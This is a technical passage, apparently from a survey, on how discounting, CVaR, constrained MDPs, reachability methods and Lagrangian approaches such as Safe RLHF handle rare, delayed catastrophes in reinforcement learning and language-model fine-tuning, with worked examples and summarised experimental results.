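At γ = 0.99 and α = 5 per cent, avoiding the loss is worth 1.3 to the agent, so it still skips a precaution that requires giving up 5. It takes the precaution once α falls to about 1.3 per cent. As with EVaR, it would then also give up 761 to avoid the same chance of an immediate loss, and no α makes it take the precaution once the discounted loss itself falls below 5.

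An equivalent definition of CVaR, the dual form, shows why it can't undo the discounting of a delayed loss. In this form, CVaR is the lowest average return that an imagined opponent can bring about by changing the probabilities of the runs, without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. At α = 5 per cent, a disaster can therefore count for at most 20 times its real probability. The opponent can't change the size of a loss, so the loss is still discounted by γᵀ. As Godbout and Durand point out, the opponent also can't raise a probability of zero, since any multiple of zero is zero.

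In the running example, an α of 0.66 per cent would cancel the discount, because 1/α would equal the factor of 152 by which discounting shrinks the loss. But this α works only for a delay of 500 steps. No α could cancel the discount over 1,000 steps, because that would require a factor of about 23,000, and the probability of a 1 in 1,000 disaster can't rise by more than a factor of 1,000.

A very small α can even make the agent less careful. Suppose the precaution reduces the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. At α = 0.01 per cent, the worst runs are all disasters with or without the precaution. The precaution then only lowers the score by 5, so the agent skips it, even though it would prevent four out of five disasters. To avoid this, α has to be well above the risk that remains after the precaution.

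The formula also assumes that returns don't vary for any other reason. With the noisy rewards described earlier, the return at γ = 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 71, which is more than the discounted loss of 66. If the noise is normally distributed, only about 8 per cent of disasters fall among the worst 1 per cent of runs. Avoiding the danger is then worth about 0.24 at that level instead of 6.6, so the agent skips the precaution after all. At γ = 0.9999, the noise is ten times as large, but the discounted loss is about 9,500. Practically every disaster then falls among the worst 1 per cent of runs, and avoiding the danger is worth about 790.

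### Why the best policy depends on the past

A risk-neutral agent can ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to every option. An agent that maximises CVaR can't. The reason is visible in another way of writing CVaR, where G is the return:

CVaR_α = max over k of { k − (1/α) · E[max(k − G, 0)] }

The k that maximises the expression is the VaR. For any fixed k, maximising the expression means minimising the average shortfall below the target k. How much a loss adds to this shortfall depends on how far the run already is above or below k.

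Suppose the target is 0 and, on the last step, the agent can accept a gamble that wins 12 or loses 10 with equal probability. If its total so far is 0, the gamble raises the average shortfall from 0 to 5, so it refuses. If its total is −20, the gamble lowers the average shortfall from 20 to 19, so it accepts. If its total is 20, it can't fall below the target and has no reason to prefer either choice. The best action therefore depends on the total so far as well as the state of the environment. An agent that is certain to finish far enough above its target will also ignore a disaster. In the running example, a margin of 66 is enough at γ = 0.99.

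*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) summarises a solution that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011. Bäuerle and Ott's method adds the discounted reward collected so far to the state. The agent receives no reward during the run, and at the end it receives a penalty equal to the amount by which its total discounted reward falls below k. For a fixed k this is an ordinary risk-neutral problem, so the Bellman equation applies. An outer search then finds the best k.

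The accumulated reward can take any value, so the enlarged problem takes a lot of computation to solve. One shortcut is to learn the distribution of future returns and choose, at every step, the action with the best CVaR from there on. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites counterexamples in which this rule finds neither the policy with the best CVaR for the whole run nor the best policy under nested CVaR.

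### A decomposition that overstates the score

Another line of work adds the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated reward. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover the range with a modest grid. The method uses the dual form one step at a time:

CVaR_α[G] = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_αξ(s′)[G | s′]

The opponent multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by ξ(s′), which can't exceed 1/α, and the agent continues from s′ at the risk level αξ(s′). The equation is correct for a fixed policy. A widely used algorithm from 2015 also relied on it to find the best policy, by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level.

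Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this can fail however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 50 per cent and a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state always pays 10. In the other, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The worst half of runs averages 0 if the agent takes the certain 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the algorithm calculates 4.

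The error comes from the order of the choices. CVaR reflects the reweighting that is worst for a policy the agent has already committed to. If the agent takes the 0, that reweighting puts all the weight on the state with the choice. If the agent gambles, it puts only 40 per cent there. The algorithm instead fixes the reweighting before the agent acts, so a single reweighting has to work against both actions. The worst one for the agent puts 60 per cent of the weight on that state and gives a value of 4.

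Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated score is always at least as high as the true CVaR of the resulting policy. This is worrying in a safety method because any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They trace the gap to the risk levels that the step-by-step calculation assigns to each state, which may not correspond to any single set of worst runs. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial α, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Neither paper's objection applies to methods that track accumulated reward.

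### Learning from the worst runs

Large problems rule out exact calculation, so most practical methods use a policy gradient. The agent runs its current policy N times, keeps the αN runs with the lowest returns and adjusts the policy in the direction

(1/αN) · Σ (Gᵢ − q) · ∇ log π(run i)

The sum covers only the runs it kept, and q is the highest return among them. The last factor is the direction that makes the actions in run i more likely. Since Gᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad runs less likely, most strongly for the worst runs.

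*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes three problems with the method. At α = 5 per cent, it discards 95 per cent of the data. It never learns from successful runs, because they are not among the worst, a problem the paper calls "blindness to success". And if the runs it keeps all have the same return, every Gᵢ − q is zero and the policy stops changing.

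All of these problems can occur in the running example. If the agent trains on batches of 400 runs at α = 5 per cent, the worst 20 runs in each batch count. At least two-thirds of the batches contain no disaster. In these batches, the worst runs are those in which the agent took the precaution, which have a return of −5. If there are 20 or more of them, the 20 that count all have the same return and the update is zero. If there are fewer, q is 0 and the update makes the precaution less likely. Only the occasional batch with a disaster makes the precaution more likely.

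Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a maze with a reward of 16 at the goal. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20 per cent of runs and imposes an average penalty of 32, while a longer route avoids the guard. The short route has the better average return, but the long route has the better CVaR at 5 per cent. During training, the standard method took the long route in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was among the worst 5 per cent. Most of the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the goal and had the same return of −32, so the agent learned nothing from them.

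Larger batches don't help when such a flat tail is wider than α. With α at 5 per cent and 400 runs per batch, if 25 per cent of runs share the lowest return, the method has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates.

### Using more of the data

CeSoR, the remedy from Greenberg and colleagues, changes training in two ways. First, α starts at 1, so that the agent learns from all runs, and falls to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. Second, a sampler learns which conditions lead to low returns, such as an expensive guard, and makes them more frequent. Importance weights correct for the altered frequencies. In the maze, the agent learned the short route with the gradual schedule alone, and did not learn from successful runs with the sampler alone. With both, it learned the long route.

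The second test of CeSoR was a driving game with α = 1 per cent. The agent follows a car that may brake hard at any of 20 moments, each time with a probability of 0.2 per cent, so an emergency stop occurs in about 4 per cent of runs. CeSoR kept a larger distance from the car, avoided the rare accidents that a risk-neutral agent had, and lowered the CVaR cost by 28 per cent. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In a third task, allocating computer servers, the standard method kept eight servers running all the time, while CeSoR used five and added more when demand rose.

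CeSoR works only if designers can control the conditions that matter, so they have to know about the danger. The experiments also limited the importance weights to between 1/5 and 5. If a simulator for the running example made half of the skips end in disaster, each disaster would need a weight of 1/500. The limit would raise that weight to 1/5, so disasters would count 100 times too much.

Luo and colleagues observe that a cautious agent often needs to act differently from a risk-neutral one in only a few states. Their policy mixes a risk-neutral part, which learns from all the data, with an adjustable part. In a similar maze, the adjustable part mattered mainly near the start, where the two routes separate. The mixture helps less when caution requires different behaviour almost everywhere.

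*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but replaces any return above a cap C with C. The method follows from the formula with the target k. The shortfall max(k − G, 0) equals k − min(G, k), so for a fixed k, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average of min(G, k). If C equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return gives that policy.

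In the running example at γ = 0.99 and α = 1 per cent, the best policy takes the precaution and always has a return of −5, so the right cap is −5. A run in which the agent skips the precaution and nothing happens then scores −5 instead of 0, the same as taking the precaution. The average for skipping becomes −5.06, so the agent now correctly prefers the precaution, but by a margin of only 0.06, which comes entirely from the one run in 1,000 that ends in disaster. Without discounting, the margin would be about 10.

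Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent runs and never lets it fall below a minimum set by the designers. Mead and colleagues tested this in a harder version of the guarded maze at α = 5 per cent, with six training runs per method. All six agents trained with return capping learned the long route. None of those trained with the standard gradient reached the goal. With a stronger version of the standard gradient, based on PPO, two agents learned the long route, one learned the short route and three failed. The minimum cap had a large effect in the mazes, where a high one led agents to settle for the short route. In a spacecraft landing task, a minimum based on doing nothing was unreliable, and the team had to train a risk-neutral agent first to find a better one.

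Luo and Delage pursue the same goal differently, by adding a VaR gradient, which uses every step of every run, to the usual CVaR gradient. This works because CVaR is the average of the VaR over all levels up to α, and VaR, unlike CVaR, has a correct Bellman equation based on risk levels. The addition speeds up learning without changing the objective. They compared the methods with only 20 runs per update, of which the standard gradient uses just two at α = 10 per cent. In a maze, the new method quickly learned the safe route, which return capping sometimes missed. In the landing task, at α = 20 per cent, only the new method came close to always landing on the side without random rewards. It is not yet known whether its VaR component converges from any starting point.

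These experiments show that better use of data can turn a failing CVaR agent into a successful one. They provide little evidence about rare disasters, because none of the tasks has a 1 in 1,000 loss hundreds of steps after the decision. The guard is present in one run out of five, and the noisy regions in the other mazes and in the landing task give a random reward on every visit. Mead and colleagues also used γ = 0.99 throughout.

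### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Pérez Mendoza and Godin do train for the worst 0.1 per cent. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates very rare extremes from less rare ones. The method chooses a threshold, fits a standard curve (the generalised Pareto distribution) to the losses beyond it, and calculates the CVaR from the curve. Suppose 5 per cent of runs lose more than 100, and the excess over 100 averages 20 and falls off exponentially. The average loss in the worst 0.1 per cent of runs is then

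100 + 20 · (1 + log(0.05/0.001)) ≈ 198

The estimate is based on 5 per cent of the runs instead of 0.1 per cent. If the curve fits badly at every threshold, the algorithm uses the ordinary estimate instead.

Their main test is deep hedging, in which a neural network trades a stock to offset the losses of someone who has sold an option on it. The stock starts at 100, and the option pays out only if the price is above 140 after 63 trading days. Ordinary price movements hardly ever take the price that high, but about one simulated path in 40 contains a sudden jump, usually upwards. They trained two networks that differed only in whether they used the ordinary CVaR estimate or the extrapolated one.

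| Hedging loss | Ordinary estimate | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| All paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths are 3,000 simulations from the 0.1 per cent with the highest option payouts. The advantage on these paths appeared both with 400,000 training paths and with 50,000, of which only 50 belong to the worst 0.1 per cent. More training paths did not clearly improve either network.

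The result is less decisive than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison over four training runs, extrapolation made early training faster and steadier, but both methods reached a similar CVaR after about 20 of 50 passes through the data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn that lower losses on selected extreme paths don't mean that overall risk falls by the same amount.

Extreme losses can be extrapolated from moderate ones only if losses come in many sizes, as hedging losses do. In the running example, the loss is either 0 or 10,000, so a thousand harmless runs provide no basis for extrapolation.

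### CVaR training of language models

Language model training usually doesn't discount rewards within a response, so it neglects catastrophic outcomes mainly because they are rare. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the average score a reward model gives to responses, so many good responses can outweigh a few terrible ones.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changed this by updating the model only on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. As in CeSoR, training starts with the full batch and gradually narrows to the fraction α. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and continue online comments and other texts without toxicity. The results below are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

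| Task | Ordinary RLHF | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic prompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 across three runs. Lowering α from 40 to 20 per cent raised the average score on film reviews from 1.57 to 1.76 but made the text slightly less fluent by the usual measure, perplexity.

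CVaR training also achieved a higher average score than ordinary RLHF across all prompts. If ordinary RLHF had maximised that average, no other method could have scored higher, so part of the gain probably comes from how training proceeds, or from letting the model move further from its starting point, rather than from risk aversion.

These results concern difficult prompts more than rare failures. The batches mix easy and hostile prompts, so the lowest scores come mostly from the hostile ones, and the table reports averages over hostile prompts. At α = 20 per cent, a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 responses makes up at most half a per cent of the objective, five times its probability.

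Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR separately to the possible responses to each prompt, which better matches the problem of a model that only rarely answers a question badly. A second network predicts the threshold k for each prompt and risk level, so responses above the threshold also contribute to the update. The model receives α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution when they use it. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, a single model trained this way performed about as well as separate models trained for each risk level. Building α into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt.

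This is consistent with Godbout and Durand's advice to train separate policies. Their result concerns agents that update the risk level α during a run, whereas this model keeps the α it receives at the start, so it acts as a family of separate policies that share most of their parameters.

### Which α, and how much data

CVaR corrects for the rarity of a disaster but not for its delay, which has to be handled through γ. Once γ is close to 1, a tiny α is seldom necessary. Without discounting, the agent in the running example takes the precaution even at α = 100 per cent. Designers willing to give up 17 to avoid the danger can set α to 59 per cent, and those willing to give up 100 can set it to 10 per cent. At 0.1 per cent the agent would give up almost 10,000, as much as the disaster destroys.

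An agent that uses CVaR still needs roughly 3,000 skips for a good chance of meeting the disaster. Until it does, its estimated CVaR of skipping is 0 at every α, as with entropic risk, so it keeps skipping. After that, it needs less data than the roughly 16,000 skips a risk-neutral agent needs. At α = 5 per cent without discounting, the CVaR of the loss from skipping is 200, while the precaution costs 5. One disaster in a sample of fewer than 40,000 skips is therefore enough for the agent to choose the precaution. For the same reason, the agent also accepts precautions that cost 15 or 150, which risk-neutral designers would reject.

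## Limits on expected cost in constrained decision processes

Entropic risk and CVaR both measure a disaster in the same units as ordinary reward, so designers still have to decide how much reward a disaster is worth. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The return can represent the plant's yield, but they think it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for the explosion when human lives are at stake. Designers can instead measure harm separately from reward and set a limit on the harm.

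### The constrained MDP

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, and the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At every step the agent receives a cost c as well as a reward r. It has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · r_t] while keeping E[Σ γ_cᵗ · c_t] ≤ d

The limit d is the cost budget. Costs have their own discount factor γ_c, which may differ from γ.

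To put the running example in this form, we remove the loss of 10,000 from the reward and record a cost of 1 if the disaster happens. With γ_c = 1, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. Suppose the designers accept at most one disaster in 2,000 runs, so d is 0.0005. An agent that always skips the precaution has an expected cost of 0.001, twice the limit. The best policy that meets this limit takes the precaution in half of the runs. This holds for any γ and any delay, so the agent can keep γ at 0.99 for its ordinary rewards without discounting the cost of a late disaster.

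The limit does not depend on how much the precaution reduces reward. If the precaution reduced reward by 500 instead of 5, the agent would still have to take it in half of the runs. A limit on expected cost is also risk-neutral. If the cost measures damage, a loss of 10,000 in one run out of 1,000 counts as much toward the limit as a loss of 10 in every run.

### The multiplier as a learned penalty

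Most algorithms for constrained MDPs use the Lagrangian method, which combines the two accounts into one score:

return − λ · (cost − d)

For a fixed multiplier λ, this is an ordinary decision problem with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts λ after each batch of runs:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while the agent stays below it, so designers don't have to guess how large the penalty should be.

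In the running example, skipping the precaution saves 5 and adds 0.001 to the undiscounted cost. The agent therefore always skips if λ is below 5,000 and never skips if λ is above 5,000. At exactly 5,000, every mixture of the two choices has the same score, so the score does not distinguish the mixture that meets the limit exactly from the others.

Massiani and colleagues show the same difficulty with an agent that has only two actions, a safe one that earns nothing and a risky one that earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. With γ at 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, they calculate that the agent should take the risky action 10 per cent of the time. A penalty p for failure makes the risky action worth 1 − 0.1p. If p is below 10, the agent always fails, and if p is above 10, it never takes the risk. At p = 10, all policies score the same, including the one that always fails.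 Every limit above zero leads to the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't reflect how much risk the designers allow.

The discounted limit also understates the probability of failure. A policy that takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time fails 10 per cent of the time, but it meets a limit of 1 per cent because the failure comes one step later and is discounted by γ = 0.1.

The strong duality theorem guarantees that, with the right multiplier, some policy is optimal for both the constrained problem and the penalised one. Massiani and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee an algorithm will find that policy among the others with the same score. A cost limit of zero avoids this problem because the agent doesn't have to balance reward against cost. Any penalty above the threshold in their earlier theorem then gives the best safe policy.

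When the limit is above zero, the multiplier may never settle. Suppose the algorithm measures costs perfectly in the running example. λ rises by 0.0005η per update while the agent skips and falls at the same rate once it stops skipping, so the agent alternates between always skipping and never skipping. Over all of training it averages one disaster in 2,000 runs, as required, but an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment has about an even chance of deploying the version that always skips. Choosing at random between saved versions for each new run would meet the limit.

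### When the cost is discounted as well

Many algorithms discount costs at the same rate as rewards, so the later a failure happens, the less it counts toward the limit. The table compares the expected cost of always skipping the precaution, a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, with a limit of 0.0005.

| γ_c | Expected cost of skipping | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0000066 | yes |
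| 0.999 | 0.00061 | no |
| 0.9999 | 0.00095 | no |
| 1 | 0.001 | no |

At γ_c = 0.99, the careless policy's discounted expected cost is little more than 1 per cent of the budget, even though the policy fails twice as often as the designers allow. The multiplier therefore stays at zero, and the program reports that the agent meets the limit.

Benchmarks usually state a limit for a whole episode, so the code has to convert it into a discounted one. The usual conversion assumes that costs arrive evenly over the T steps of the episode:

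discounted limit = d · (1 − γ_cᵀ) / ((1 − γ_c) · T)

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) converts a limit of 10 per cent on the share of dangerous actions into a limit of 10 on the discounted cost. At γ_c = 0.99, a steady rate of one dangerous action in ten gives a discounted cost of 10.

A disaster happens at a single step rather than being spread evenly over the episode. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the formula converts the limit of 0.0005 to 0.00005, and the careless policy is still well within the converted limit. That limit allows a 1 in 131 chance of disaster at step 500 but only a 1 in 20,000 chance at the start. For disasters before about step 229, it is stricter than the designers intended, and for later ones it is more lenient.

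Discounting rewards and costs equally can even allow a policy that is certain to fail. Suppose that at every step an agent can take a gamble that earns 1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the run in disaster. With both discount factors at 0.99 and a limit of 0.0005 on expected discounted cost, the agent could gamble for 68 steps and then stop, or refuse for 69 steps and gamble at every step from then on. Both policies meet the limit and have a discounted return of about 50, so the algorithm's criteria give no reason to prefer the first, even though the second is certain to end in disaster eventually.

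### Limits on the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this by defining risk as the probability that a run ever reaches an error state, with no discount. They record a cost of 1 once, after an error state, so the expected sum of costs equals that probability. Their algorithm maximises

ξ · value − risk

The weight ξ starts at 0, so the agent first looks for the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step and stops when the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

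If rewards are discounted but risk is not, the best policy may have to change over time, and an algorithm that looks for a fixed policy can oscillate. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore also consider discounting risk at the same rate as reward. They point out that, for a fixed ξ, this gives the same best policies as the original reward with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. Equal discounting thus reduces the constraint to an ordinary penalty, which must exceed 761,000 in the running example.

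They suggest a compromise in which the agent learns with discounted risk, while the algorithm uses a second, undiscounted estimate to determine when to stop raising ξ. This would work in the running example. When ξ passes 1/761,000, the agent starts skipping the precaution, the undiscounted estimate rises to 0.001, and the algorithm goes back to the last acceptable ξ.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested both versions on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. The agent earned 1 for reaching either of two goals, one of them close to the edges, and each move had a 21 per cent chance of going astray. With γ = 0.9 and without enforcing a limit on risk, the average value was 0.46, but the risk from two starting squares exceeded the limit of 13 per cent. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442 and met the limit in every square outside the error states. Both versions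 of the algorithm found the same policy, which fell between these two. The test provides little evidence about long delays because the grid is so small that the agent is never far from an error state.

The grid also shows why limiting risk differs from avoiding variable returns. Geibel and Wysotzki found that heading for the error states as fast as possible gave no higher variance than heading for the goals, so an agent that avoids variance would have no reason to avoid failure.

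Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, likewise combine a discounted return with a limit on the undiscounted probability of failure. In one of their examples, a gamble earns 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of failure, and the agent can repeat it or leave for a safe state. With γ at 0.95 and the limit at 60 per cent, the best policy is to gamble once and, after surviving, to gamble again with a probability of 40 per cent. The first gamble uses up 50 of the 60 percentage points. The remaining 10 apply to the half of runs that survive, so the agent may take a further 20 per cent risk of failure in those runs, which equals a 40 per cent chance of gambling again.

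The right action therefore depends on how much of the risk allowance remains, even though the state is the same before each gamble. An agent that reset its allowance to the full 60 per cent after every success would keep gambling and would certainly fail. The algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues updates the allowance after every action. It searches a tree of possible futures and solves a small optimisation problem to choose the probability of taking each possible next action. A predictor trained on the algorithm's earlier runs estimates the payoff and risk beyond the tree. The algorithm handled problems with millions of states, but using the predictor gives up formal guarantees. The search also ends at a fixed horizon, and a run that hasn't failed by then counts as safe. With a horizon of 400 steps, the algorithm would find no risk in the running example.

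Discounting only the rewards also affects when the agent takes risks. The agent with the 1 in 100,000 gamble would gamble only in the first 50 steps, because earlier rewards count for more while a disaster counts the same whenever it happens. The agent using entropic risk did the opposite, taking precautions at first and later stopping.

In a task that never ends, an undiscounted limit rules out every constant hazard, because even a risk of one in a billion per step makes failure certain in the long run. Geibel and Wysotzki's convergence guarantee for undiscounted risk also requires that runs be sure to end, or that endless runs incur infinite costs. Designers of a permanent system can set the limit for a fixed period, such as one year of operation, and include in the state the time left in that period and the unused part of the limit.

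### Which runs the limit averages over

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost even if many individual runs exceed it. If an agent starts in many different situations, a limit of 1 in 2,000 on the overall chance of disaster allows a 5 per cent chance in 1 per cent of them, provided the others are safe.

Ma and colleagues instead apply the limit separately to every starting state from which some policy can meet it. Each state then needs its own multiplier, so they train a second neural network to supply it. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the agent easily meets the limit and positive where the limit restricts the agent. It grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit, so a very large multiplier warns that the agent is in such a state.

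They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. A robot collects rewards in an arena while avoiding obstacles, and each unsafe action has a cost of 1. The limit was 10 per cent unsafe actions, and an episode that exceeded it counted as dangerous. The comparison included Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps meant to keep the cost within the limit.

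| Method | Button task: return | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes | Goal task: return | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per state | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 of 100 | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 of 100 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 of 100 | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 of 100 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 of 100 | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 of 100 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 of 100 | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 of 100 |

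The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit on average, but roughly half or more of their episodes exceeded it. Per-state limits reduced this share to a few per cent but also lowered the return. Part of the improvement may come from the agent with per-state limits being more cautious overall, since it stayed well below the 10 per cent average. Giving the other methods a limit of 6 per cent would make the comparison fairer.

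Separate limits for each state would not help in the running example, because every run starts in the same state and the limit still averages over everything that happens by chance afterwards. The Safety Gym results concern violations that happen about once in ten steps, so they are weak evidence about disasters that happen once in 1,000 runs.

### Asking whether failure can be avoided at all

For failures that must never happen, such as a collision, designers can rule out violations in every state the agent visits. Reachability methods compute the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Many of these methods use the worst future value of a danger signal, so safe steps can't offset a crash.

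Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to random environments by estimating the probability φ of any future violation. It is 1 in a state that violates the constraint, and in any other state it is the average of φ over the possible next states. This equation contains no discount factor, but they add one for learning:

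p(s) = max{violation now, γ · p(s′)}

The first term is 1 or 0. The equation needs γ to rule out incorrect values. Suppose a robot circles forever through safe states. Without γ, the equation only requires these states to have the same value, so 0.3 would satisfy it as well as the correct value of 0. With γ below 1, only 0 satisfies it. The discounted reachability equation that Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019 uses γ for the same purpose.

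The discount again hides distant failures. In the running example at γ = 0.99, p after skipping is 0.0000066 instead of 0.001.

Discounting matters less when the allowed risk is zero. It never turns a positive number into zero, so Ganai and colleagues can require the discounted cost to be zero and still rule out every violation. With perfect estimates, an agent in the running example would then take the precaution at any γ, but in practice a neural network's estimates are hardly precise enough to distinguish 0.0000066 from 0.

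The discount matters again if no option is perfectly safe, because Ganai and colleagues define the safest policy as the one with the lowest discounted cost. In the earlier example, a precaution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an immediate disaster, while skipping it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk 500 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.00001 for taking the precaution and 0.0000066 for skipping it, so skipping it counts as the safest policy even though it is 100 times more likely to cause a disaster. Ganai and colleagues prove that the agent returns to safety whenever it can, but only in deterministic environments and only if γ is close enough to 1.

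In tests that included Safety Gym, their method achieved the best balance between reward and violations. On one task, an earlier reachability method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A Lagrangian version of PPO with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. With that limit, the multiplier can only rise, because costs are never negative.

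Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a discount factor in training but not in the safety check. They first train a backup policy that steers the system into a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. This policy scores βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it fails, where β is a discount factor below 1. A lower β makes late arrivals count for less, but any safe arrival still scores higher than a failure. A second policy then learns the task. Before each action, the program simulates the backup policy and adjusts the action so a safe return remains possible.

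They tested the method on a simulated vehicle and quadrotor, each following a path designed to leave the safe area. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes after each training run.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup policy and adjusted actions | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
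| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

A high fixed penalty was far safer than either method with an explicit limit. The aim was zero violations, the case in which a large enough penalty works in theory. With adjusted actions, the agent was just as safe or slightly safer and followed the path much more closely. When Yun and colleagues removed the adjustment after training on the quadrotor, no episode was safe.

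The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model and a backup policy that reaches the safe region within a set time. It covers failures however long they are delayed, since the system can stay in the safe region indefinitely. It doesn't cover the running example, where skipping leads to disaster with some probability. A limit of zero would forbid skipping, but only if the model included the danger.

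### A test in network security

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compares a limit on cost with CVaR training. Silva trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network against an intruder for 500 steps per episode. The main limit was 50 computer restorations per episode, since each one takes the machine offline. Other limits applied to firewall changes and to restorations without visible evidence of an attack. Rewards were discounted at γ = 0.99, while the multipliers depended on undiscounted totals for each episode.

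In the study, an episode counts as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, which is taken as a sign that many computers are compromised.

| Agent | Training runs | Episodes | Average return | Restorations per episode | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, simple network | 1 | 200 | −3,937 | 316 | 1.5% |
| Reward only, graph network | 3 | 600 | −3,979 | 355 | 3.5% |
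| CVaR | 1 | 100 | −5,131 | 430 | 9.0% |
| Constrained, graph network | 3 | 600 | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.0% |
| Random actions | 3 | 140 | −5,149 | 426 | 10.7% |
| No action | 3 | 140 | −6,792 | 0 | 0.0% |

The limits controlled the costs they applied to. Agents trained on reward alone exceeded the limit on restorations in every episode, while the constrained agents exceeded it in only 2 of 600 episodes, partly because a rule blocks further restorations once the budget is used up. Two longer training runs gave similar results.

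The figures on catastrophes are much weaker evidence. The CVaR agent had one training run of 100 episodes, half as long as the runs it is compared with, and the worst tenth of that run is only 10 episodes. Its return, restorations and catastrophe rate are all close to those of random actions, which suggests it had barely learned anything. Silva also attributes the result to too little varied experience at that stage of training. The 9 per cent therefore doesn't show that CVaR makes catastrophes more likely.

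The constrained agent's rate of zero is hard to interpret because an agent that did nothing also had no catastrophic episodes, and its return was slightly higher than the constrained agent's. None of the limits applied to catastrophes, so the constrained agent may have kept the alert level low by acting less. Even if the measure is good, no catastrophes in 600 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5 per cent, which is five times the risk of skipping the precaution in the running example.

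Delay had little effect on the limits themselves, because each cost arises as soon as the agent acts. The experiment therefore can't show whether undiscounted totals would make an agent prevent a harm that appears hundreds of steps later.

### Rare harms in language models

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Lagrangian method to language models. Human raters judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of responses separately. Developers use these judgements to train one model to predict helpfulness, which serves as the reward, and another to predict harm, which serves as the cost. Training maximises the average reward while a multiplier keeps the average cost below a limit, so developers don't have to choose a fixed weight for harm relative to helpfulness.

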